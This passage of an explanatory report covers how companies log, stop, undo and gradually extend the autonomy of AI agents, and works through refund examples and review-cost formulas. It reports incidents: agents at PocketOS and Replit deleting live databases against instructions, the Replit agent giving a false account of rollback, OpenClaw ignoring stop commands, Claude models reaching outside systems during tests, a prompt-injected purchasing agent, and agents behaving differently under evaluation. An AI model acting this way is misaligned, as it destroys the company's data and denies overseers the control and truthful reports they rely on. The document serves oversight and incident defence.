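| Tool call | A $900 refund on the espresso machine | The error came before the payment system |
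| Result | Payment accepted at 10:43 | The money has left the shop |
| Approval | The clerk's name, the time and the text on the screen | Whether the clerk could have spotted the mismatch |

Sure would also keep the policy decisions that applied and whatever the agent read from or wrote to its memory. In one of CAGE-1's invented cases, a personnel agent's memory contains a leave exception that a different employee once received. Without a record of that memory, nobody could explain why the agent offered the exception again.

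Running the agent again can't replace these records, because the agent may act differently and the policy or the order may have changed since. The records also need a shared run number so that an investigator can match an approval in one system to a payment in another. Ordinary activity logs often lack such links, which may be why 84% of security decision-makers claimed visibility into AI but only 49% could audit every agent action.

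Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products in their index provided detailed traces of the agent's actions. Another six showed a summary of the model's reasoning without a detailed record of its tool calls. A reader of such a summary might learn that the agent had refunded a faulty item, but not which order it applied the refund to. A company using such a product can record the tool calls itself, at the gate between the agent and the company's other systems.

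An agent's later explanation of its actions is not a record of them either. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, as quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The model wrote that reply in answer to Crane's question, and the reply may not describe what led to the deletion.

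### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The patching agent deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to. An agent could also delete its own log without any attacker involved, for example when somebody asks it to free up disk space. Even if the agent never touches its log, investigators can't fully trust it if the agent could have edited it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. For example, the software that passes on the agent's tool calls can write each log entry and send it to a separate account that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Sure also calls for the records to include hashes, which are short codes calculated from an entry's contents. If someone later changes $900 to $90, the code will no longer match,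 unless they can replace the code too.

A log of the agent's tool calls can still omit what the tools do. It might show that the agent called a reporting tool, but not that the tool then sent customer data to an outside server. The agencies therefore recommend using several independent monitoring systems and comparing the agent's reports with other systems' logs. For a refund, the shop could compare the agent's log with the payment provider's statement.

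### Finding the entry that matters

If an agent handles 400 refunds a day and each adds 15 entries to its log, the log grows by 6,000 entries a day. At five seconds an entry, a clerk would need more than eight hours to read them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that much of what agents log is repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for oversight. An incorrect refund may also look normal in every entry, because the agent read an order, checked the policy and paid a plausible amount.

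The shop will find more by searching for particular problems. For example, it could list all refunds on orders more than 30 days old where nobody recorded a fault. The agencies suggest prioritizing cases where a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer refused an action, and auditing changes to identities and permissions. Random checks are still necessary, because a search finds only the kinds of mistake somebody thought to look for.

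Recording everything creates a security problem too. A complete log contains customers' messages and perhaps passwords, so it is worth stealing. The shop could store a reference to each document instead of a copy, but if somebody later edits the document, the shop loses the version the agent read. A sensible compromise is to keep full copies for actions that move money or change records, and shorter entries for simple lookups.

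### From an alert to a repair

Suppose the shop has another agent that corrects delivery addresses, usually about five a minute. After a software update, it starts replacing correct addresses with old ones at 20 a minute. Monitoring software compares this rate with the usual one and raises an alert.

The first response is to pause the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that can do this automatically, or cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The pause should block new tool calls but keep the agent's memory and unfinished work for investigators. Some requests may already be waiting in other systems, so the company has to find and cancel those separately.

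The shop then withdraws the agent's credentials, because it will seldom know at first whether the update or an intruder caused the problem. If it was the update, pausing the agent may have been enough. But an intruder who has copied the agent's key can keep changing addresses while the agent is paused.

To repair the addresses, the shop needs the old ones, which it has only if the log or a backup kept them. It also has to trace where the wrong addresses went. The warehouse may have printed labels from them, and correcting the customer database won't bring back a parcel that has already shipped.

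In the review, the shop works out why the agent made the changes, why the alert came when it did, and what has to change before the agent gets its access back. The agencies advise reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. The shop might let the agent suggest corrections but not make them until somebody has tested the update.

Automatic pauses can hold up legitimate corrections. If the alarm triggers at ten changes a minute, a busy week before Christmas could set it off. An attacker who knows the threshold can avoid the alarm by making nine changes a minute. Like a spending limit, a rate alarm catches sudden faults but misses slow ones, so the shop still needs spot checks.

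### Stopping one run, one agent or every agent

A run is an agent's work on a single task, such as one customer's refund. If the agent gets stuck repeating a step, the shop can stop that run and let the others continue, though the next email will start a new one. Stopping the agent ends all its runs and switches off whatever starts them. This is the right response to the faulty address update, since every run would repeat the mistake. Stopping every agent makes sense when the same problem affects them all, for example if a thief has the administrator's key to the platform they run on.

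It can be hard to decide what to stop when agents pass work to each other. If an attacker controls the mail agent that writes a shop's refund tickets, stopping one refund won't prevent more false tickets. The shop has to stop the mail agent and hold the tickets it has already written. Until the shop knows where the false tickets come from, stopping the whole chain may be safer.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products in their index. Four had no documented stop option even though they can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The index runs only to the end of 2025, so these products may have gained one since. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the agent from use altogether. An employee who isn't sure that anything is wrong may hesitate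 to halt all of the company's agents.

An agent can ignore a command to stop, so a command is not a reliable stop control. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that the agent lost this instruction when its software condensed the conversation. It then kept trying to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and described having to run to the computer that hosted the agent to end the program.

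Yue's messages gave the model more text to process, but the model could still keep making tool calls. Ending the program stopped the calls regardless of what the model wrote. A company's stop control should likewise work outside the model, and the person on duty should be able to reach it from anywhere. The company can test this by starting a harmless run on a weekend and timing how long that person takes to stop it.

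### How much harm a delay allows

If an agent makes harmful changes at a steady rate, the total depends on how long it keeps going:

harmful actions before the stop = harmful actions per minute × minutes to detect and halt them

The address agent makes 20 harmful changes a minute. It will have made 10 if the shop halts it after 30 seconds, and 600 if the shop takes 30 minutes.

Noticing an agent's mistakes sooner often prevents more harm than halting it faster. Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong changes a minute for 30 minutes, because nobody notices for 28 minutes and halting it takes another two. Halving the time to halt it would prevent 20 wrong changes, while halving the time to notice would prevent 280. A speed limit helps even before anybody notices. If software allowed the agent only five changes a minute, it could make at most 150 in half an hour.

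The same calculation applies to slow mistakes. The refund agent that made 12 wrong payments a day for three weeks made 252 in total. A better stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew the agent was making mistakes.

But the formula counts actions, and one action can do enormous damage. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single request, so no one watching could realistically have stepped in. A company has to block such actions in advance or be able to undo them.

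### What a company can undo

When an agent edits files under version control, a system that keeps every earlier version, programmers can undo the edits and restore the exact earlier text. But this doesn't reverse anything faulty code did while it was running, such as sending 500 emails.

The shop can only compensate for a mistaken payment. It can ask the customer to return the $900, but that is a second transaction, and the customer may refuse or have spent the money. If the agent wrongly refused a refund, the shop can apologize and pay it later, though the customer may have gone without a kettle for a month.

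Nobody can reverse the disclosure of data. If the agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the shop can ask the stranger to delete it but can't check that no copy remains. Passwords are a partial exception because the shop can change an exposed one so that it no longer works, but it can't change a customer's home address or medical history.

### Staging, delays and backups

Staging means preparing a change in a place where it has no effect yet. In an example from Sure, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a supplier, but company policy requires extra approval for payments above $50,000. The software doesn't send the payment to the bank until the approval arrives. The agent has already done nearly all the work, and if the approver says no, the company has no money to recover.

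Computing reports that the PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a problem and decided to delete a storage volume. The damage spread beyond staging because the agent had found a long-lived access token that also worked on live data.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had believed the tests were cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Somebody should therefore try to reach the internet and the live systems from inside a test environment before an agent starts work there, and try again whenever the configuration changes.

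A delay can make a deletion reversible for a while. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that people requested on its website, but it carried out requests from software immediately, including the agent's. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the company has since recovered the database and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms the change. Any company with a safeguard in the screens its staff use should check whether agents can bypass it.

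A delay helps only if it is longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. A delay of 48 hours would have been enough for the deletion, which Crane knew about within a day, but not for the refund errors that went unnoticed for three weeks.

PocketOS also had backups, but the recent ones were on the same volume as the database, so the agent's request deleted them too. Computing reports that the company worked from a three-month-old backup for two days until Railway recovered the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. A company needs at least one recent backup that its agents' credentials can't reach, and it should regularly test that the backup can be restored.

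### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app for it on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code from ordinary-language instructions. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes, and repeated the warning 11 times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, replied that it had run unauthorised commands after its database queries came back empty.

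The freeze was only an instruction to the model. At the time, Replit used one database for both development and the live app, and the agent had permission to change it. SaaStr accepts some of the blame, since its team had never considered that development and the live app might share a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that describes a rollback covering database changes. Lemkin accused the agent of lying, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, which could explain the wrong answer without deception. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. A company should keep its recovery instructions where staff can find them without asking the agent.

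Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

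According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data from a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as deleting a column, take effect only when the user publishes the app. Before then, Replit flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and asks for approval. A user who approves without reading could still lose a column of customer data. The agent also writes the published app's code, which can change live data, so a bug could damage records without the agent touching the database.

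For such cases, Replit keeps a continuous history of the live database, seven days by default, and can restore it to any second in that period. Restoring removes all data added after that point. Suppose an app takes 50 orders an hour and a bug starts damaging records at noon. If the owner notices at 6 pm and restores the noon version, 300 genuine orders disappear unless the owner has copied them first.

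The restore doesn't change the app's code, so the owner also has to roll back and republish the code, or the same bug will damage the restored records. If the owner doesn't notice the mistake until the eighth day, the default history doesn't go back far enough. Some plans offer up to 28 days of history or daily backups, but the owner has to choose them before the mistake happens.

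## What evidence should earn an agent more autonomy

Good backups and a working stop control limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but a company still has to decide when the agent may act without approval. To avoid authority creep, it can treat each increase in autonomy as a promotion and settle in advance what evidence is required, who decides, and what would reverse the increase.

### Promoting an agent in stages

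The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which a company extends an agent's access and independence step by step and uses continuous evaluation to decide when to extend them further and when to reduce them. The readiness levels in CAGE-1 follow a similar order: the agent starts in a sandbox, then reads, then acts with approval, then acts alone within limits. Cheng and colleagues also want promotion to depend on demonstrated reliability. None of them specifies how many cases an agent should handle correctly before it moves up.

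The table applies this advice to the shop's refund agent, using example numbers. A serious error here means paying the wrong person or amount, or refusing a legally required refund.

| Stage | Test for entering it | Who decides | What moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Staff do the task often and can check the results | Head of customer service | Nothing, as the agent is not yet running |
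| 2. Test on saved cases | Written limits on cases, tools and amounts | Head of customer service | Cases that the written limits don't cover |
| 3. Run beside staff, without effect | 500 saved cases with no forbidden action | Head of customer service | Any attempt at a forbidden action |
| 4. Act with approval | 3,000 live cases with no serious error | Head of customer service | A serious error in a request to a clerk |
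| 5. Act alone on 5% of cases | 1,000 approval requests with no serious error, and a successful stop-and-repair drill | Finance director | One serious error, or a new model |
| 6. Widen the share | 600 unapproved refunds with no serious error | Finance director | One serious error, a new model or a jump in complaints |

The task has to be narrow enough to test. "Refunds" is too broad, but testers know which cases to collect for "card refunds of up to $100 on a single order of kitchen appliances." If the shop later raises the limit to $500, that is a new task, and the agent should start again on saved cases, because larger refunds attract different customers and more determined fraudsters.

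The saved cases should include awkward ones. Sure lists out-of-date information, conflicting policies, unauthorised requests and missing approvals. CAGE-1 also has testers replay a request after changing one condition. For example, the shop could submit a $150 refund without a clerk's approval, which the software should hold, then resubmit it with approval, which the software should let through. A system that held both requests would be unusable, yet it would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests.

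In the third stage, the agent records what it would have done while a clerk handles the same case without seeing the agent's answer. The shop handles 400 refunds a day, so it can compare 3,000 pairs of decisions in about eight days. When the two disagree, another employee should judge which was right, since clerks make mistakes too. The shop also learns the clerks' error rate this way. If clerks get one refund in 100 wrong and the agent gets one in 500 wrong, customers would be better off if the shop promoted the agent.

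Running an agent beside staff can't show how it handles customers' reactions, such as an argument over a refusal, because customers never receive its decisions. The agent therefore needs a period of live work in which staff approve its decisions, and then 5% of cases to handle on its own. Software should choose those cases at random, because if staff hand over the easy ones, a clean record shows little about how the agent would handle the rest. At 20 refunds a day, a clerk can check every one afterwards.

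CAGE-1 also scores controls from 0 to 4 in 12 areas, such as tool safety and auditability, and an agent should score at least 3 in the high-risk areas before it goes into production. A written ban on refunds above $100 would score 2, and a payment system that rejects them would score 3. These scores complement the error counts, because an agent with excellent controls could still regularly refund the wrong order.

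### Who may promote and who may demote

In the example, the finance director decides when the agent may pay refunds without approval, because the head of customer service gains from faster refunds. Demotion should be easier than promotion, so anyone on duty could move the agent back a stage, but only the named person could move it up again.

The company also has to keep control of these settings away from the agent and the team that builds it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving to riskier ones by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) argues that the condition for halting an agent should belong to the organisation's governance body, not be a number that a developer chose.

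Many companies may have nobody to decide when an agent has earned more autonomy. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports a survey of 101 American quality and technology leaders. Of the enterprises running AI in production, 37% had no named function accountable for its quality. The sample was small, and the study came from QualiZeal, which sells testing services.

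### How much a clean record proves

If an agent makes errors at a rate f, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

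| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Time at 400 checked cases a day | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Less than a day | 5 days |
| 300 | 1% | Less than a day | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 days | 50 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7.5 days | 150 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 75 days | About 4 years |

The bound is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. But even after 100 refunds without an error, the true rate could still be 3%, which would cost the shop about $15,000 in three weeks.

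The calculation favours companies with many similar cases. Sure's 90-day plan for a first evaluation reserves the last 30 days for testing and scoring. In that time, the shop processes 12,000 refunds. A manufacturer that makes ten supplier payments a day makes 300, so even a month without errors can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a good agent that errs once in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 and failing the test. Moving an agent back after one serious error will sometimes demote a good one, which is acceptable if the shop only has to do a week of extra approvals. If the rule also covered minor errors, such as a badly worded email, the agent would never leave training.

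A case should also count as clean only if somebody would have noticed an error. If reviewers catch only a share d of errors, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(n × d). If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's experiment, the upper bound after 3,000 apparently clean cases is about 0.7%. The shop would need about 22,000 such cases to get it below 0.1%. This matters most in the approval stage, where approval fatigue makes reviewers miss more errors.

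### What weakens the inference

The formula assumes the cases are independent, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page. The page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when errors share a cause. If the shop's main danger is an outdated policy file that would make every refund wrong on the day it appeared, the 3,000 clean refunds count as only eight clean days. That record is compatible with a bad day nearly one day in three. The shop would learn more about this danger by checking fewer refunds a day for two months than by checking every refund for a week.

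Later cases may also differ from those in the trial. The agent might get 0.1% of familiar refunds wrong but 5% of refunds for furniture, which the shop started selling after the trial. If furniture makes up a tenth of refunds, the overall error rate rises to about 0.6%. Software can limit the damage by sending any refund outside the tested range to a clerk.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose what to send the agent. A fraudster who finds a message that works will send it again, so a random sample of honest customers can't put an upper bound on losses from prompt injection. Evidence about attacks has to come from people who try to break the agent, and from limits on what the agent can do if they succeed.

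The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can also behave differently under evaluation, and they recommend varying the conditions and timing of tests. Checks on live work are better evidence than another round in a test environment, provided nothing in the agent's input reveals when the checks happen.

A team can mislead itself by repeating tests until it gets the result it wants. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. If a team tests ten versions with that error rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore record every attempt and test the winning version on new cases before promoting it.

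A model update can force an agent to start its track record over. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) describes retesting as one of the challenges that technology leaders see for 2027. A shop that required 3,000 refunds issued without approval, at 20 a day, would wait 150 days. If the vendor replaced the model more often than that, the agent would never qualify.

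The shop can avoid starting over if its vendor lets it keep the old version for a while. It can run the new model on the 3,000 cases whose right answers it already knows and have staff check only the cases where the answer changed. If the two models agree on 2,940, staff have 60 to check. The new model can then run beside the old one on live cases before it takes over. An update that adds a new tool needs more testing than this, because the agent had no chance to misuse that tool in the old cases.

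### When reviewing an action pays

A clean record gives a company an estimate of how often an agent errs. Whether that rate is low enough depends on what an error costs and what a review achieves. If p is the chance of an error, d the share of errors that review catches and L the loss from an error, reviewing an action pays when

cost of review < p × d × L

An agent that has handled 3,000 cases without an error could still have an error rate as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the expected loss on an unreviewed $50,000 supplier payment is $50. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves $6.80 per payment, and one who catches 89%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check caught, saves $44.50. At a wage of $30 an hour, $6.80 pays for almost 14 minutes of review, so even a poor reviewer is worth having for payments of this size.

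For a $90 refund with the same chance of error, the poor reviewer saves about one cent and the good one eight cents. The review takes a clerk 33 seconds, which costs about 28 cents. The shop should leave such refunds to an automated check, as long as the check costs less than eight cents and seldom blocks legitimate refunds. If it wrongly stopped 0.4% of them and each took $20 of staff time to sort out, those mistakes would add eight cents per refund, and the check would no longer save money.

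When a company adds a second reviewer, d should be the share of errors missed by the first check that the second reviewer catches. A first check that catches 89% of errors leaves $5.50 of expected loss on the $50,000 payment. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only about 5% of the commands that the software had missed. At that rate, a person's review would be worth 28 cents, roughly the cost of half a minute of the clerk's time. A careful reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would be worth $2.75.

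The rule can also give the number of clean cases, n, that a company needs before it stops reviewing. If 3/n replaces p, review costs more than it saves once n exceeds 3 × d × L ÷ cost of review. If a review costs 50 cents and catches 80% of errors, the shop needs about 430 clean cases for $90 refunds and 240,000 for $50,000 payments. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the worst error rate that fits the record, but it shows why an agent can earn autonomy over refunds within days and may never earn it over large payments.

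### Losses a company could not survive

The rule compares averages, which works when losses are small and frequent enough to even out. It can be badly misleading for a rare loss that would end the business.

The shop's agent might take an action 400 times a day, with a 1 in 5 million chance each time of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $2 per action. If a review costs $3 and would catch every error, then under the rule, the shop should skip it. Over ten years the shop would take the action about 1.5 million times and save $4.4 million on reviews, more than the $2.9 million it could expect to lose. But it would also have about a one in four chance of suffering the $10 million loss at least once. If it could not pay, it would go out of business, and the average saving would not help it.

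The shop also could not learn from experience that the chance is below 1 in 5 million. That would take 15 million clean cases, or about 103 years at 400 cases a day.

For actions like this, the company should limit the possible loss before debating the error rate, for example with a backup that the agent can't delete or a daily cap on payments. If it can't, it should bar the agent from taking the action or require approval, however good the agent's record is.

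### A model of how much to review

Darapaneni and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without review. They call that share a, the cost of one review c, and the expected harm from one unreviewed action h. A further number, β, represents how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a(1 + βa)

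The first part is the cost of reviews, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. When the harm h is below the review cost c, the total cost is lowest at a = (c − h) ÷ 2βh, or at full autonomy if that value exceeds 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of actions alone. If harm rises to 80% of the review cost, the share falls to 8%. Once harm exceeds the review cost, people should review every action.

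In the simpler rule's terms, h is p × L. The model has no equivalent of d, so it assumes that a reviewer catches every error. For the $50,000 payment, h is $50, so under the model the company should review every such payment at $10 each. Under the simpler rule, a review that catches only 13.6% of errors isn't worth its $10 cost, because it saves only $6.80. Given how people performed in the approval experiments, the lack of d is a serious flaw in the model.

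The model handles spreading errors better than the simpler rule, which treats each action separately unless L includes the action's later effects. In the example of the 40 overpriced orders, catching the first would have prevented the other 39, so if each order wasted $100, L for the first order is $4,000. A company that enters $100 will review too little.

Darapaneni and colleagues call their equation conceptual and acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. They also conclude that a company should set autonomy separately for each class of action and allow none where the law requires a human decision. The simpler rule is more useful to a company choosing a threshold today because the company can measure p and d in its own trials, though it should count linked errors in L.

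### What companies do in practice

Surveys show that many companies let some agents act alone based on automated tests, but few trust those tests completely. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents already allowed certain low-risk changes to go live without human review. Another 24% were building systems to permit this within a year. The combined 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

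The drop may reflect differences in who answered more than a change across companies. Each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the August group had 140 people. More of them were final decision-makers on AI purchases than in June, though the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, a repost of VentureBeat's article on its June survey, reports 66% of all 157 respondents, including those without autonomous agents. The comparable August figure is 47%. Only 5% of the June respondents fully trusted the automated evaluations that would decide such releases.

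In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release knew of at least one agent or AI feature that had passed testing and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Passing an offline test is therefore poor grounds for skipping the later stages. The result doesn't mean that most tests are worthless, because a company that releases 20 features a year, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one.

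Other surveys suggest that companies prefer to keep people involved. In July 2025, 43% of 603 business and technology leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technologists in which agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited autonomy. In a survey reported in *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (Campus Technology, 2026), only 8.5% of respondents wanted an agent that detects a fault to handle the whole incident and leave people to review it afterwards. About 30% wanted it to raise the alarm and let a person decide on the repair. None of these surveys shows what evidence would persuade respondents to give agents more autonomy.

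No company appears to have published a case in which it raised or lowered an agent's autonomy based on criteria it had stated beforehand. ExxonMobil comes closest, with a procedure described by Zheng and colleagues. Reviewers rate what a system can do, ask whether the risk is acceptable at the matching level of autonomy, and, if it isn't, move down one level at a time until it is. If the risk is too high even with a person fully in control, the company redesigns the system.

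Their paper also gives conditions for changing a system's autonomy later. The system that repairs drilling data could start by giving advice, then move to supervised action as the company gains confidence in it and gets better at reversing its changes. It could return to giving advice if operating conditions changed. Parts of the oil-well adviser could start to act once software can reliably verify small, reversible tasks. But Zheng and colleagues report no such move, and they set no error rate or number of cases that would justify one.

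Two companies have changed how much autonomy they give an agent after seeing evidence. Amazon added a second person's review after the Kiro disruption, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users after its experiment with 1,053 testers. Neither company appears to have announced in advance what result would lead to the change.
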